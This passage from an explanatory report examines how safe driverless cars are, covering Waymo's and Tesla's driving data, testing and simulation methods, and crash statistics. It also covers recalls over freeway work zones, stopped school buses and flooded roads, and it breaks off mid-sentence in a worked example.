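In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. American drivers together cover that distance in less than an hour, but a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

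A safe car could easily fail this test. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even a car with a tenth of the human rate would fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing one death in the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same method, and allowing two raises it to about 578 million.

Stricter safety targets also increase the number of test miles needed. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets a target of half the human death rate, with a safety factor of two, and calculates that this requires 844 million miles without a death.

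Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to answer harder questions:

| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for people, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for people, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

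The number of miles required in the last row depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. Showing that they cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles, while 578 million would probably be enough to show 80% fewer.

### What Waymo's miles show about deaths

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. That exceeds every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, but none of the figures for deaths, the lowest of which is 275 million. Reaching 275 million miles would not be enough by itself, because the calculation also requires that no deaths occur over those miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths but includes them among crashes with a "serious injury or worse". It says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

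Waymo's cars are unlikely to be several times as deadly as the national average, provided that the crash count is complete. Waymo's comparison with human drivers implies about three crashes with a serious injury or a death. Even if all three were fatal, the true rate would very probably be below about 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

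The national average is also a poor benchmark for Waymo. It covers motorcycles, heavy trucks and every kind of road, while Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas. The crashes are also counted differently. National statistics count a crash between two human drivers against the miles of both cars, but a crash between a Waymo and a human driver counts against Waymo's miles alone. Waymo points out that this can make a fleet look twice as dangerous as equally safe human drivers.

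A commenter on *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, called a billion miles of data a laughably easy goal. Fleets are growing, so the commenter may well be right. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving couldn't practically prove a car safe before its release, and Waymo's total doesn't change that. Waymo got most of its miles by selling rides, after it had already decided on other grounds that its cars were safe enough.

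More miles also don't help much if the car keeps changing. In a discussion among safety engineers in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) called the RAND paper dated and pointed out that every software update could invalidate the experience before it. If each update reset the count, Waymo, which drives millions of miles a week, would need 275 million miles between updates.

That is the extreme case, because most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. Waymo combines data from all its software versions, and defends this as normal practice in car safety research. But data from several years can't rule out a new fault in last week's version.

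Koopman added that the human death rate is hard to determine and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering figure. Ladkin (2025), replying in the same discussion, did not consider the calculation dated and noted that aerospace researchers had done similar work almost 25 years before RAND. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Koopman's objections are reasons why 275 million miles might not be enough, and neither engineer offers a reason to think that fewer would be enough.

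### Making the tests faster

Since driving alone takes so long, testers also stage dangerous situations on a track or in simulation, but it is hard to choose which ones. A scenario with ten variables, such as the rain and the speed of a cyclist, has 10 billion versions if each variable has ten possible values. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) concludes that nobody can test every scenario even within one operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is designed to drive in. Testers also can't work out a crash rate from a hand-picked set of scenarios unless they know how often each one occurs on the road.

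*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) instead simulates ordinary traffic and estimates how often it turns dangerous. The simulation records how many seconds away from a collision the car came, and a run counts as dangerous if that number falls below a threshold. This avoids having to define correct driving, which can be impossible. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Close calls are more common than crashes, so the tester also learns from runs that end safely.

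Liu and Feng's remedy, called dense deep reinforcement learning, uses an AI model to control the vehicles around the car under test. The model learns by trial and error to make hostile maneuvers. The method is called "dense" because it removes from the training data the moments when nothing dangerous could happen. Liu and Feng report that this greatly reduces the variance that makes rare events hard to learn from.

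Testers who make dangerous situations more common have to correct for it afterward. If drivers cut in 1,000 times as often in the simulation as they do on real roads, each resulting crash should count as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate therefore depends on knowing how often real drivers cut in. If that figure is ten times too low, the estimated rate of such crashes will be too. Accelerated testing reduces the miles a developer needs, but someone still has to measure rare behavior on real roads.

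### Can each "nine" really take the same amount of work?

Karpathy described to Patel a "march of nines," in which each tenfold cut in failures takes the same amount of work. This seems to conflict with the long-tail formula. With a = 2, the formula implies that each tenfold cut in unseen situations takes 100 times as much data as the one before.

Both can be true if the effort needed to gather a given amount of data falls fast enough. Waymo's second 10 million autonomous miles, for example, took about a tenth as long as its first 10 million. A developer whose fleet and computing power kept growing fast enough could put the same effort into each nine and get 100 times as much data as for the one before.

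Karpathy's rough pace at Tesla was one nine every two years, which at a = 2 would require ten times as much data every year. Waymo's road miles have grown far more slowly, from about 20 million autonomous miles by 2020 to 271.3 million rider-only miles by mid-2026, or roughly 14 times as many after six years. The real growth was somewhat larger, because the later figure leaves out supervised test miles. At a = 2, 14 times the data would cut the unseen share to a little over a quarter of what it was, a gain of about half a nine.

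In those years Waymo expanded from the suburbs of Phoenix to 15 cities. If a is near 2, much of the improvement must have come from sources besides extra miles, such as better use of each recording, simulation, or lessons that carried over between situations. Karpathy's rule is about engineers' work, which includes all of these, while the formula counts only encounters.

The number of nines also depends on the unit. One death per 100 million miles is eight nines per mile, but ten nines per decision at Vance's figure of 100 decisions per mile. Likewise, an agent whose errors compound over a long task would need more nines per step than per task. A forecast based on nines therefore needs a starting failure rate and a target that are both in the same unit.

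More driving alone could not add many nines. If every vehicle in the United States logged its driving for a year, the total would be nearly 3 trillion miles, about 11,000 times what Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by mid-2026. If a = 2 and lessons don't carry over between types, all that data would add about two nines.

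## How do companies turn driving into training data, and can others obtain it?

Most of what a car records is routine. Before a recording can improve the software, someone has to find the few useful seconds in it, work out what the car should have done, and turn the answer into training examples. Companies deploy their cars, find the errors, retrain the software and deploy it again, a cycle they call a data flywheel. Waymo describes its flywheel in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Neither post gives figures for how much any one step improves the driving.

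### One rare event, step by step

Suppose a van on a freeway cuts across three lanes in front of a driverless Waymo, and the Waymo brakes much harder than it needs to. Someone has to notice this even though there is no crash and the passenger doesn't complain. Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lambert. At an average of 12.5 mph, which is typical of Waymo's city driving data, that is more than 300,000 hours of recordings a week. Watching it all would take about 7,800 people working full time.

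Waymo uses an AI model called the Critic for most of this work. The Critic goes through the recordings and flags poor driving, including unsafe or illegal behavior, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking, so it has a good chance of catching the hard stop. Riders and local residents report other incidents.

Engineers then collect similar moments from the archive, because one clip is rarely enough to train on. They often search by having a neural network turn each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers, and then picking the clips whose numbers are closest to those of the original. Labeling software marks what each clip contains, such as the van, its path and the moment it started to move over. This is easier than interpreting the scene from the moving car, because the software doesn't have to answer within a fraction of a second and can use the end of a clip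 to interpret the beginning.

The clips show the mistake but not the correct response. Waymo therefore generates better maneuvers for the same situation, such as braking earlier and more gently, and trains on those. It also varies the situation in simulation. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (2024) that one event could become thousands or tens of thousands of variations. The van might become a truck, for example, or the road might be wet.

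Waymo then retrains the software. It trains models that are too big to run in a car, then trains smaller ones to imitate them, which Dolgov said works much better than training small models directly. It also trains the software by trial and error in simulation, rewarding good driving and penalizing bad. Waymo then runs the new version through test scenarios, the Critic checks whether the fault is gone, and Waymo reviews the update's safety before releasing it.

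Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo explained in 2025 that it adapts the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same large AI model. If that model misreads a certain kind of scene, the car may handle it badly, the simulator may reproduce it wrongly, and the Critic may flag nothing. Reports from people outside the company don't depend on that model, but they don't guarantee a fix, as the school district found when it tried to help with Waymo's school-bus problem.

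### Why replaying a recording is not enough

The simplest simulator plays back a recording and lets the new software drive in it. This works until the new software drives differently from the original car. If it brakes half a second earlier for a van, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording and may hit the braking car. The test then shows a crash that a real driver would have avoided by slowing down. Replay can also hide bad driving by making a rude merge look harmless, because the recorded drivers don't brake or swerve in response.

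In closed-loop simulation, other road users react to what the simulated car does, and their reactions affect what it has to do next. Learning by trial and error depends on this because the car learns from the consequences of its actions.

Dolgov said a simulator has to be realistic in three ways. The sensor data must look right, other road users must behave like real ones, and events must occur about as often as they do on real roads, or at least at a known rate.

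Realistic sensor data is hard to produce because a simulated car that takes a new path needs views of the street from places where no camera has been. Some simulators rebuild a scene in 3D from the original images, but the results become unrealistic if the car strays too far from the recorded route. Waymo (2026) introduced a "world model", a simulator that instead generates the scene continuously as the car moves. It is built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on an enormous collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce the output of Waymo's sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

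Engineers can reroute the simulated car, move other road users, change the traffic lights, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

Waymo's fleet has presumably never encountered a tornado, so whatever its world model gets right about tornadoes comes mostly from other people's videos. If simulated scenes like these improve the driving, developers can get some of their rare-event data from a general model instead of a fleet. But Waymo reports no measured improvement from the world model. The rarest scenes are also the hardest to check against real recordings. Waymo has recorded many left turns, but it is unlikely to have a lidar recording of an elephant in traffic.

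World models can also make overly optimistic predictions. A model trained only on careful driving tends to predict a safe outcome even after a dangerous maneuver, because its training data contains so few bad outcomes. Developers can correct this by adding examples of dangerous driving staged in an older kind of simulator. Companies with many recordings of real mistakes and near misses can use those too.

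### How much does more data help?

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how driving models improve with scale. They trained 84 models to take five seconds of traffic data and predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. The data came from 5.6 million miles, or 447,000 hours, of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The models received the positions and speeds of objects, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, not raw images.

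The researchers measured error by how little probability a model had given to what the road users actually did. As they increased the computation used in training, the error fell along a curve of this form:

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

C is the amount of computation, a and b are constants the researchers fitted to the results (b is negative), and L∞ is a floor that the error approaches but doesn't cross. The floor may exist because people are partly unpredictable, because the dataset was limited, or because the inputs were simplified. The researchers couldn't tell which.

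Baniodeh and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional computation between a larger model and more training data. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which means it needed far more data for its size. They suggest that this is partly because most of the recordings show ordinary driving, such as going straight, so a model needs many recordings to learn the less common maneuvers.

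Several earlier studies had found that models that predicted better didn't necessarily drive better. The researchers therefore gave the models a little extra training to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulated scenarios, chosen to be interesting and varied. A model failed a scenario if it crashed, or if it got much further or less far than the human driver had. Models with larger training budgets failed less often. This is encouraging for a company with a lot of data, but the budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a law for predicting future gains. The failure count also combines crashes with cases where the model only drove more slowly or boldly than the human.

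The researchers also hid the Waymo car's own path from some models, which then had to learn from the people driving, walking and cycling around it. These models still learned to predict the car's path, and ten miles of observing others helped as much as two or three miles of the car's own driving. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so footage from elsewhere might be less useful. Still, anyone with a camera on a public road can record other people's driving for free, and this result suggests that such recordings would be fairly useful for training.

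### Do supervised miles count?

Tesla has by far the largest collection of driving data because its customers gather it, in cars that run a Level 2 driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that customers were adding about 29 million miles a day by late April, double the rate at the start of the year. That daily total was more than five times the distance in Waymo's scaling study.

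| Driving | Distance | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Data in Waymo's scaling study | 5.6 million miles | Waymo's safety drivers |
| Tesla's robotaxis, to December 2026 | 10 million miles | Unclear how much had a human supervisor |
| Waymo's rider-only miles, to June 2026 | 271.3 million miles | The software |
| Tesla customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Over 10 billion miles | The customer |

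Tesla can also collect data from cars that people are driving by hand. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called this a "Niagara Falls of data", equivalent to 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati. That is about 4.4 million hours a day, nearly ten times the total in Waymo's study. Tesla can use only a fraction of it, so it filters for the most valuable samples. Merritt (2025), summarizing a talk by Elluswamy, mentions software triggers that save rare cases such as complicated intersections and unpredictable behavior by other road users.

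This gives Tesla a large advantage in encountering rare events. At those rates, Tesla's customers would encounter a once-in-a-billion-miles event about every five weeks while using the system, and Waymo's cars would encounter one about every five years.

Waymo argues that miles driven under human supervision can't replace driverless ones, because driving with nobody in control reveals situations that human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over. It calls the attempt to turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, interprets this as a criticism of Tesla, although Waymo doesn't name the company.

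There is good reason to think Waymo is at least partly right. When a customer sees trouble coming and takes the wheel, the recording shows what the customer did, but not whether the software would have coped or how other drivers would have responded to the software. Customers also choose when to use the system, and if they turn it off whenever a street looks difficult, the recordings will contain little automated driving on difficult streets.

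But takeovers are useful data too, since each one marks a moment when a person didn't trust the software. Developers can then simulate what would have happened without the takeover. The claim that nothing can replace driverless miles also can't apply to launching a driverless service, because Waymo had no such miles before its first driverless trip. Waymo says it used to rely heavily on data from human driving. That data, along with supervised testing, was enough to start a driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix. The claim is more plausible if it's about what a company needs to keep improving once its cars drive alone.

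Tesla's record shows that mileage alone isn't enough. In January 2026, after Tesla had missed a deadline for unsupervised driving, Musk said that doing it safely would take about 10 billion miles of data. Tesla reached that total within months, but *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that customers' cars were still not ready in October, and that Tesla planned to start unsupervised driving in them only within the areas its robotaxis already cover. Waymo opened its Phoenix service after driving about 20 million miles, or 0.2% of Musk's figure.

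Comparing Tesla with Waymo doesn't isolate the value of data, because the companies differ in other ways. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps. Waymo also started in one small area with wide streets and good weather. If Tesla's problem is what its cameras can't see, more recordings from the same cameras may not solve it. No company has both Tesla's mileage and Waymo's sensors, though one that did might have progressed much faster.

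Waymo also has a commercial reason to stress driverless experience. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favor the company with the longest record. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo vice president who wrote the August post, told Axios that he wanted to counter the idea that better AI offers a shortcut. He said Waymo had tried systems in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering, and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard at the scale of its service.

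### What is hard for rivals to copy

A rival whose cars use different sensors would have to convert Waymo's recordings before training on them, because the recordings come from a particular set of cameras, lidar and radar mounted at particular points on the car. Even Waymo had to train Genie 3 further before the model could produce lidar data in the right form. The same mismatch limits what Waymo could do with Tesla's recordings, which contain no lidar data.

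Records of a system's mistakes are even more specific to that system. If a car brakes late because its software misjudges cyclists at dusk, the developer can use a clip of the incident to see what to fix. A rival's software might handle dusk well and misjudge something else. The rival could still learn from the clip that cyclists at dusk are worth testing, but it would have to run its own software to find where that software fails.

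Privacy is another obstacle to sharing. Street recordings show faces, license plates and people's homes, and a robotaxi company's records also show where its customers went. Blurring faces protects people's privacy, but it can also remove the glance that shows a pedestrian has seen the car.

Storing and processing all this data is also expensive. Waymo says its flywheel works across exabytes of data. One exabyte is a million terabytes, so at an assumed price of $10 per terabyte per month, storing just one would cost $120 million a year. Alphabet can afford that but most startups cannot, which is another reason to save only the useful moments.

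### What open data can do

Companies have published some of their recordings. Waymo offers a set of rare scenes for training end-to-end systems, and NVIDIA has released a much larger collection called PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add to these datasets with video from ordinary cameras.

A driving model typically takes images from several cameras at known positions. A dashcam supplies one view, with no exact record of how the camera moved. OpenLongTail first estimates that movement from the video, then uses a video-generating model to produce the missing side and rear views. The model starts the side views from the parts of the front view that overlap with them, and bases the rear view on earlier frames, which show places the car has since passed. It has to make up the rest, so it can't recover a cyclist who never appeared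 in the original video.

Liu and colleagues used these scenes to train Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA model that takes in images and text and outputs a driving path. They tested it in closed-loop simulation on work zones, cyclists, complex intersections and uncommon vehicles:

| Extra training | Average score | Events with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random driving clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
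| Random clips and generated rare scenes | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random clips and real rare scenes | 0.764 | 0% |

The generated scenes added 0.032 to the score, about two-thirds of what the real multi-camera recordings added. But the random clips produced about 85% of the jump from 0.534 to 0.748 that the researchers emphasize, so on this test ordinary data raised the score much more than rare data did. One likely reason is that the random clips adapted the model to the cameras and the style of driving, which it needed in every scenario.

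The test was also small. It used 53 simulated events, but the collision percentages match a total of only about 18 events, since two collisions in 18 is 11.1%. By the rule of three, zero collisions in 18 events shows only that the collision rate is below about one in six.

For the generated scenes in the table, the researchers used front-camera video from NVIDIA's own recordings, not dashcams, and generated the side views. They also converted consumer dashcam footage, and the results look plausible, but they didn't measure whether training on the converted footage improves driving.

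When Liu and colleagues added scenes from Waymo's open dataset, the model's average score stayed at 0.748, though it did better with uncommon vehicles and worse at complex intersections. To find out why, they counted what each dataset contained. NVIDIA's rare scenes included 671 in which cones or closures changed the usual path, compared with 52 in Waymo's. NVIDIA's also included 62 in which a worker or police officer directed traffic. Waymo's had none, so a developer could not have used them to prepare a car for the officer in Austin.

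Open data helps a rival with the cases it happens to cover, but the rival can't choose those cases. A company that operates a fleet can look for the cases its own software gets wrong.

### How long could the lead last?

Some companies have made quick progress with much less new data. The British company Wayve trains a single network to drive and adapts it to new places. According to the online summary *World Models & End-to-End Approaches in Autonomous Driving*, Wayve's system drove almost as well on American roads as on British ones after training on 500 extra hours of US driving, gathered in eight weeks. It learned, for example, to turn right on red, although the British equivalent, turning left on red, is illegal. The 500 hours are about a nine-hundredth of the data in Waymo's scaling study, but Wayve had already trained the system on a very large collection of data from elsewhere.

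In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues trained a driving system inside simulators they built from real recordings, then used it in a driver-assistance product. This gave them some of the benefits of closed-loop practice without a robotaxi fleet.

Both results are consistent with Dolgov's view that the hard problems are in the last 0.0001%. He told George that a developer can now combine an end-to-end network, a vision-language model and a closed-loop simulator to get a great demonstration almost immediately, or a driver-assistance system. Wayve's figures predate the driverless trials it planned for London, and Goff and colleagues' system has a human driver to catch its mistakes, so neither result shows that a company with less data can do without a human driver.

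Waymo's methods suggest that old recordings are becoming less important. Waymo now uses general models trained on other people's data to help with unusual scenes, including a world model in its simulator and a vision-language model in the car. It can get these from its sister company, but similar models are available to others. OpenLongTail uses an open video model, which took about 96 hours to adapt on 32 high-end NVIDIA chips. That would cost less than $10,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

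Waymo's accumulated mileage is also easier to match than it looks. Waymo drove 50.7 million of its 271.3 million rider-only miles in the second quarter of 2026. A rival driving at that pace could match the total in about 16 months. Tesla drove 558,000 miles without a safety monitor in its best week by late October, and at that pace it would need more than nine years.

Tesla could build the extra cars much sooner than that, but it can't buy software reliable enough to run them all without supervision. A rival with better sensors or better general models might reach that reliability with fewer recordings than Waymo needed, but it would still have to discover its own system's mistakes on real roads.

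## How safe are driverless cars now, and how much human help do they need?

Separate analyses of crash records by Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) both found that Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do. Yet the cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes and past stopped school buses, even after Waymo had updated their software to prevent it. They still get help from people in remote offices, and the companies won't disclose how often.

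### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million rider-only miles, up to June 2026, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer (55 crashes) |
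| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer (357 crashes) |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer (841 crashes) |

People outside the cars benefit too. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. They leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if it may have contributed, because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that made no contact. Waymo's crash data come from reports it must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check them. The human data come from state police records, which Waymo adjusts before comparing the two.

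NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so if some of those also go unreported, its advantage there is larger than it claims.

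Waymo also weights the human crash rates by where its cars drive. Robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often, so a citywide average would make the cars look worse than they are. After this adjustment, the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for about 500 of the 841 avoided injury crashes, so the overall result depends heavily on the human rate there. But even if the true rate were half as high, Waymo would still have about 76% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers.

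The human benchmark excludes freeways, which usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Any freeway miles in Waymo's total would therefore make its cars look slightly safer than they are. The comparison also can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, where the cars had some of their worst problems in 2026.

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals to account for chance. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. By the method Waymo uses for crash rates, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Injury crashes are more common, so the same method gives a narrower range for their reduction, 79% to 85%.

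These ranges don't allow for mistakes in the data. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and if it can't get one before publication, it marks the severity as unknown. Two more serious crashes would lower the 95% figure to about 91%.

The benchmark also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for estimating what would happen if Waymos replaced today's drivers, but it doesn't show whether Waymos are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says that comparison is difficult because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The results also don't cover driving in snow, because Waymo's cities get little of it.

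The largest gain is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. The smallest is in rear-end crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Those 88 make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals don't show which car was in front, but a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

### Why IIHS found a smaller difference

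In July 2026 IIHS reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. After removing duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, the researchers judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes in that 22%.

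The 68% and 82% figures differ mainly because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, it found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Waymo's advantage in minor crashes may look smaller than it is, because a light bump can break an expensive sensor and push the damage over the reporting threshold. Companies also report nearly every crash that qualifies, while human drivers fail to report about half of theirs.

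The city figures differ more:

| City | Waymo: crashes with any injury | IIHS: crashes people would usually report to police |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The Austin result in the IIHS study comes from a small sample. In San Francisco, some of the difference probably comes from minor damage on crowded streets, and some from changes to Waymo's software since 2024. Waymo's weighting for dense districts could also explain part of it. IIHS says only that its human drivers were in the same locations, and a robotaxi that works mostly downtown would look worse without that weighting.

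The two analyses aren't fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's own count of its miles. IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company. It found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but neither company had published the miles it drove. IIHS president David Harkey said the results show that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the reporting system can't support continuous monitoring if their use expands greatly.

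### Tesla's record is too thin to compare

The same lack of mileage data makes it hard to judge how safe Tesla's robotaxis are. Tesla hasn't made clear how many of its 10 million "autonomous" miles had a human supervisor. If supervisors prevented some crashes, a crash rate based on all 10 million miles would make the software look safer than it is.

Tesla's cars had driven only about a million miles without a safety monitor by early September 2026. At the rate in Waymo's Austin benchmark, human drivers would have about three injury crashes over that distance. Even if Tesla's cars had none, that would be barely enough evidence to suggest that they injure people less often than human drivers do, and almost no evidence about serious injuries.

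Tesla also publishes safety statistics for its customers' supervised use of Full Self-Driving. The office of Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has asked whether NHTSA evaluated Tesla's methods. Tesla counts a crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A crash 10 seconds after a customer takes over would therefore fall under NHTSA's rule but be left out of Tesla's statistics. Markey's office also asked whether Tesla misses crashes that break the car's data connection. These questions are a reason not to use Tesla's customer statistics in place of robotaxi data, but they concern supervised driving, so they don't show that the robotaxis are unsafe.

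### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn about closures and respond to them.

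On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. Waymo again restricted freeway driving, suspending it in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026).

Waymo then recalled 3,871 cars in June. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo gave two causes, which could occur separately or together. The software could fail to recognize a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Collecting more pictures of cones would help less with the second cause, since the car may detect the cones and still choose the wrong action.

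Waymo had no fix ready when it first filed the recall with NHTSA, but it had updated every affected car by June 29. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones more reliably, rank them above other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also improved how it tracks planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway operations on June 25, while *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on July 29. The dates probably differ because Waymo brought the cars back in stages.

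The cars had more trouble with closed lanes in October. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in a "rolling road block" like the one that had confused Hogan. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

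California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on November 11. The department's spokesperson called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban covers driverless testing as well as rides, though Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel. Waymo then also suspended driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars still make more than half a million trips a week on other roads.

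Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and called the incidents "largely isolated", according to Potter. They were rare compared with the number of trips, but they weren't independent. Five cars made the same mistake on one day in April, seven on a day in May, and three on a day in November. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake wherever they meet the same cones. Human drivers also drive into work zones, but one driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it.

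The November incidents also show how narrow a fix can be. June's update improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic on an open freeway, so the improvement may not have applied.

The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. Later in November, Waymo recalled its cars over a problem with closed freeway lanes but did not have a software fix ready.

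### School buses and flooded roads

Waymo's school-bus problem was caused by an August 2025 update to how its software predicts what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, according to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on, even though children might still be crossing. Waymo traced the fault in October and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17.

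Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases of Waymo robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). After the update, cars still passed stopped school buses in Austin on January 12 and 14, and Talk1370 (2026) reported another case on March 25. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

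None of the school bus passes reported by January caused a collision. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That is plausible, since people pass school buses too. But even if Waymo's cars are safer on average, they should still follow a simple rule that protects children, and parents may reasonably expect the company to enforce it in every car.

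On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. It had no final software fix when it filed the recall report with NHTSA in May, so it temporarily kept the cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Later that month, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and more trouble with floods, SFist reported.

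Keeping a car out of dangerous places is a legitimate way to make it safe, just as a human driver may stay home in a storm. But avoiding floods depends on predicting where they will be, and a taxi company can't avoid school buses or roadworks without giving up many ordinary streets.

### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

Suppose a driverless car has 80% fewer injury crashes than people in ordinary driving, but in one type of situation it is ten times as dangerous as they are. Suppose also that this situation makes up one mile in every 1,000, and that people are equally likely to crash there and elsewhere. The car's overall crash rate, as a share of the human rate, would be:

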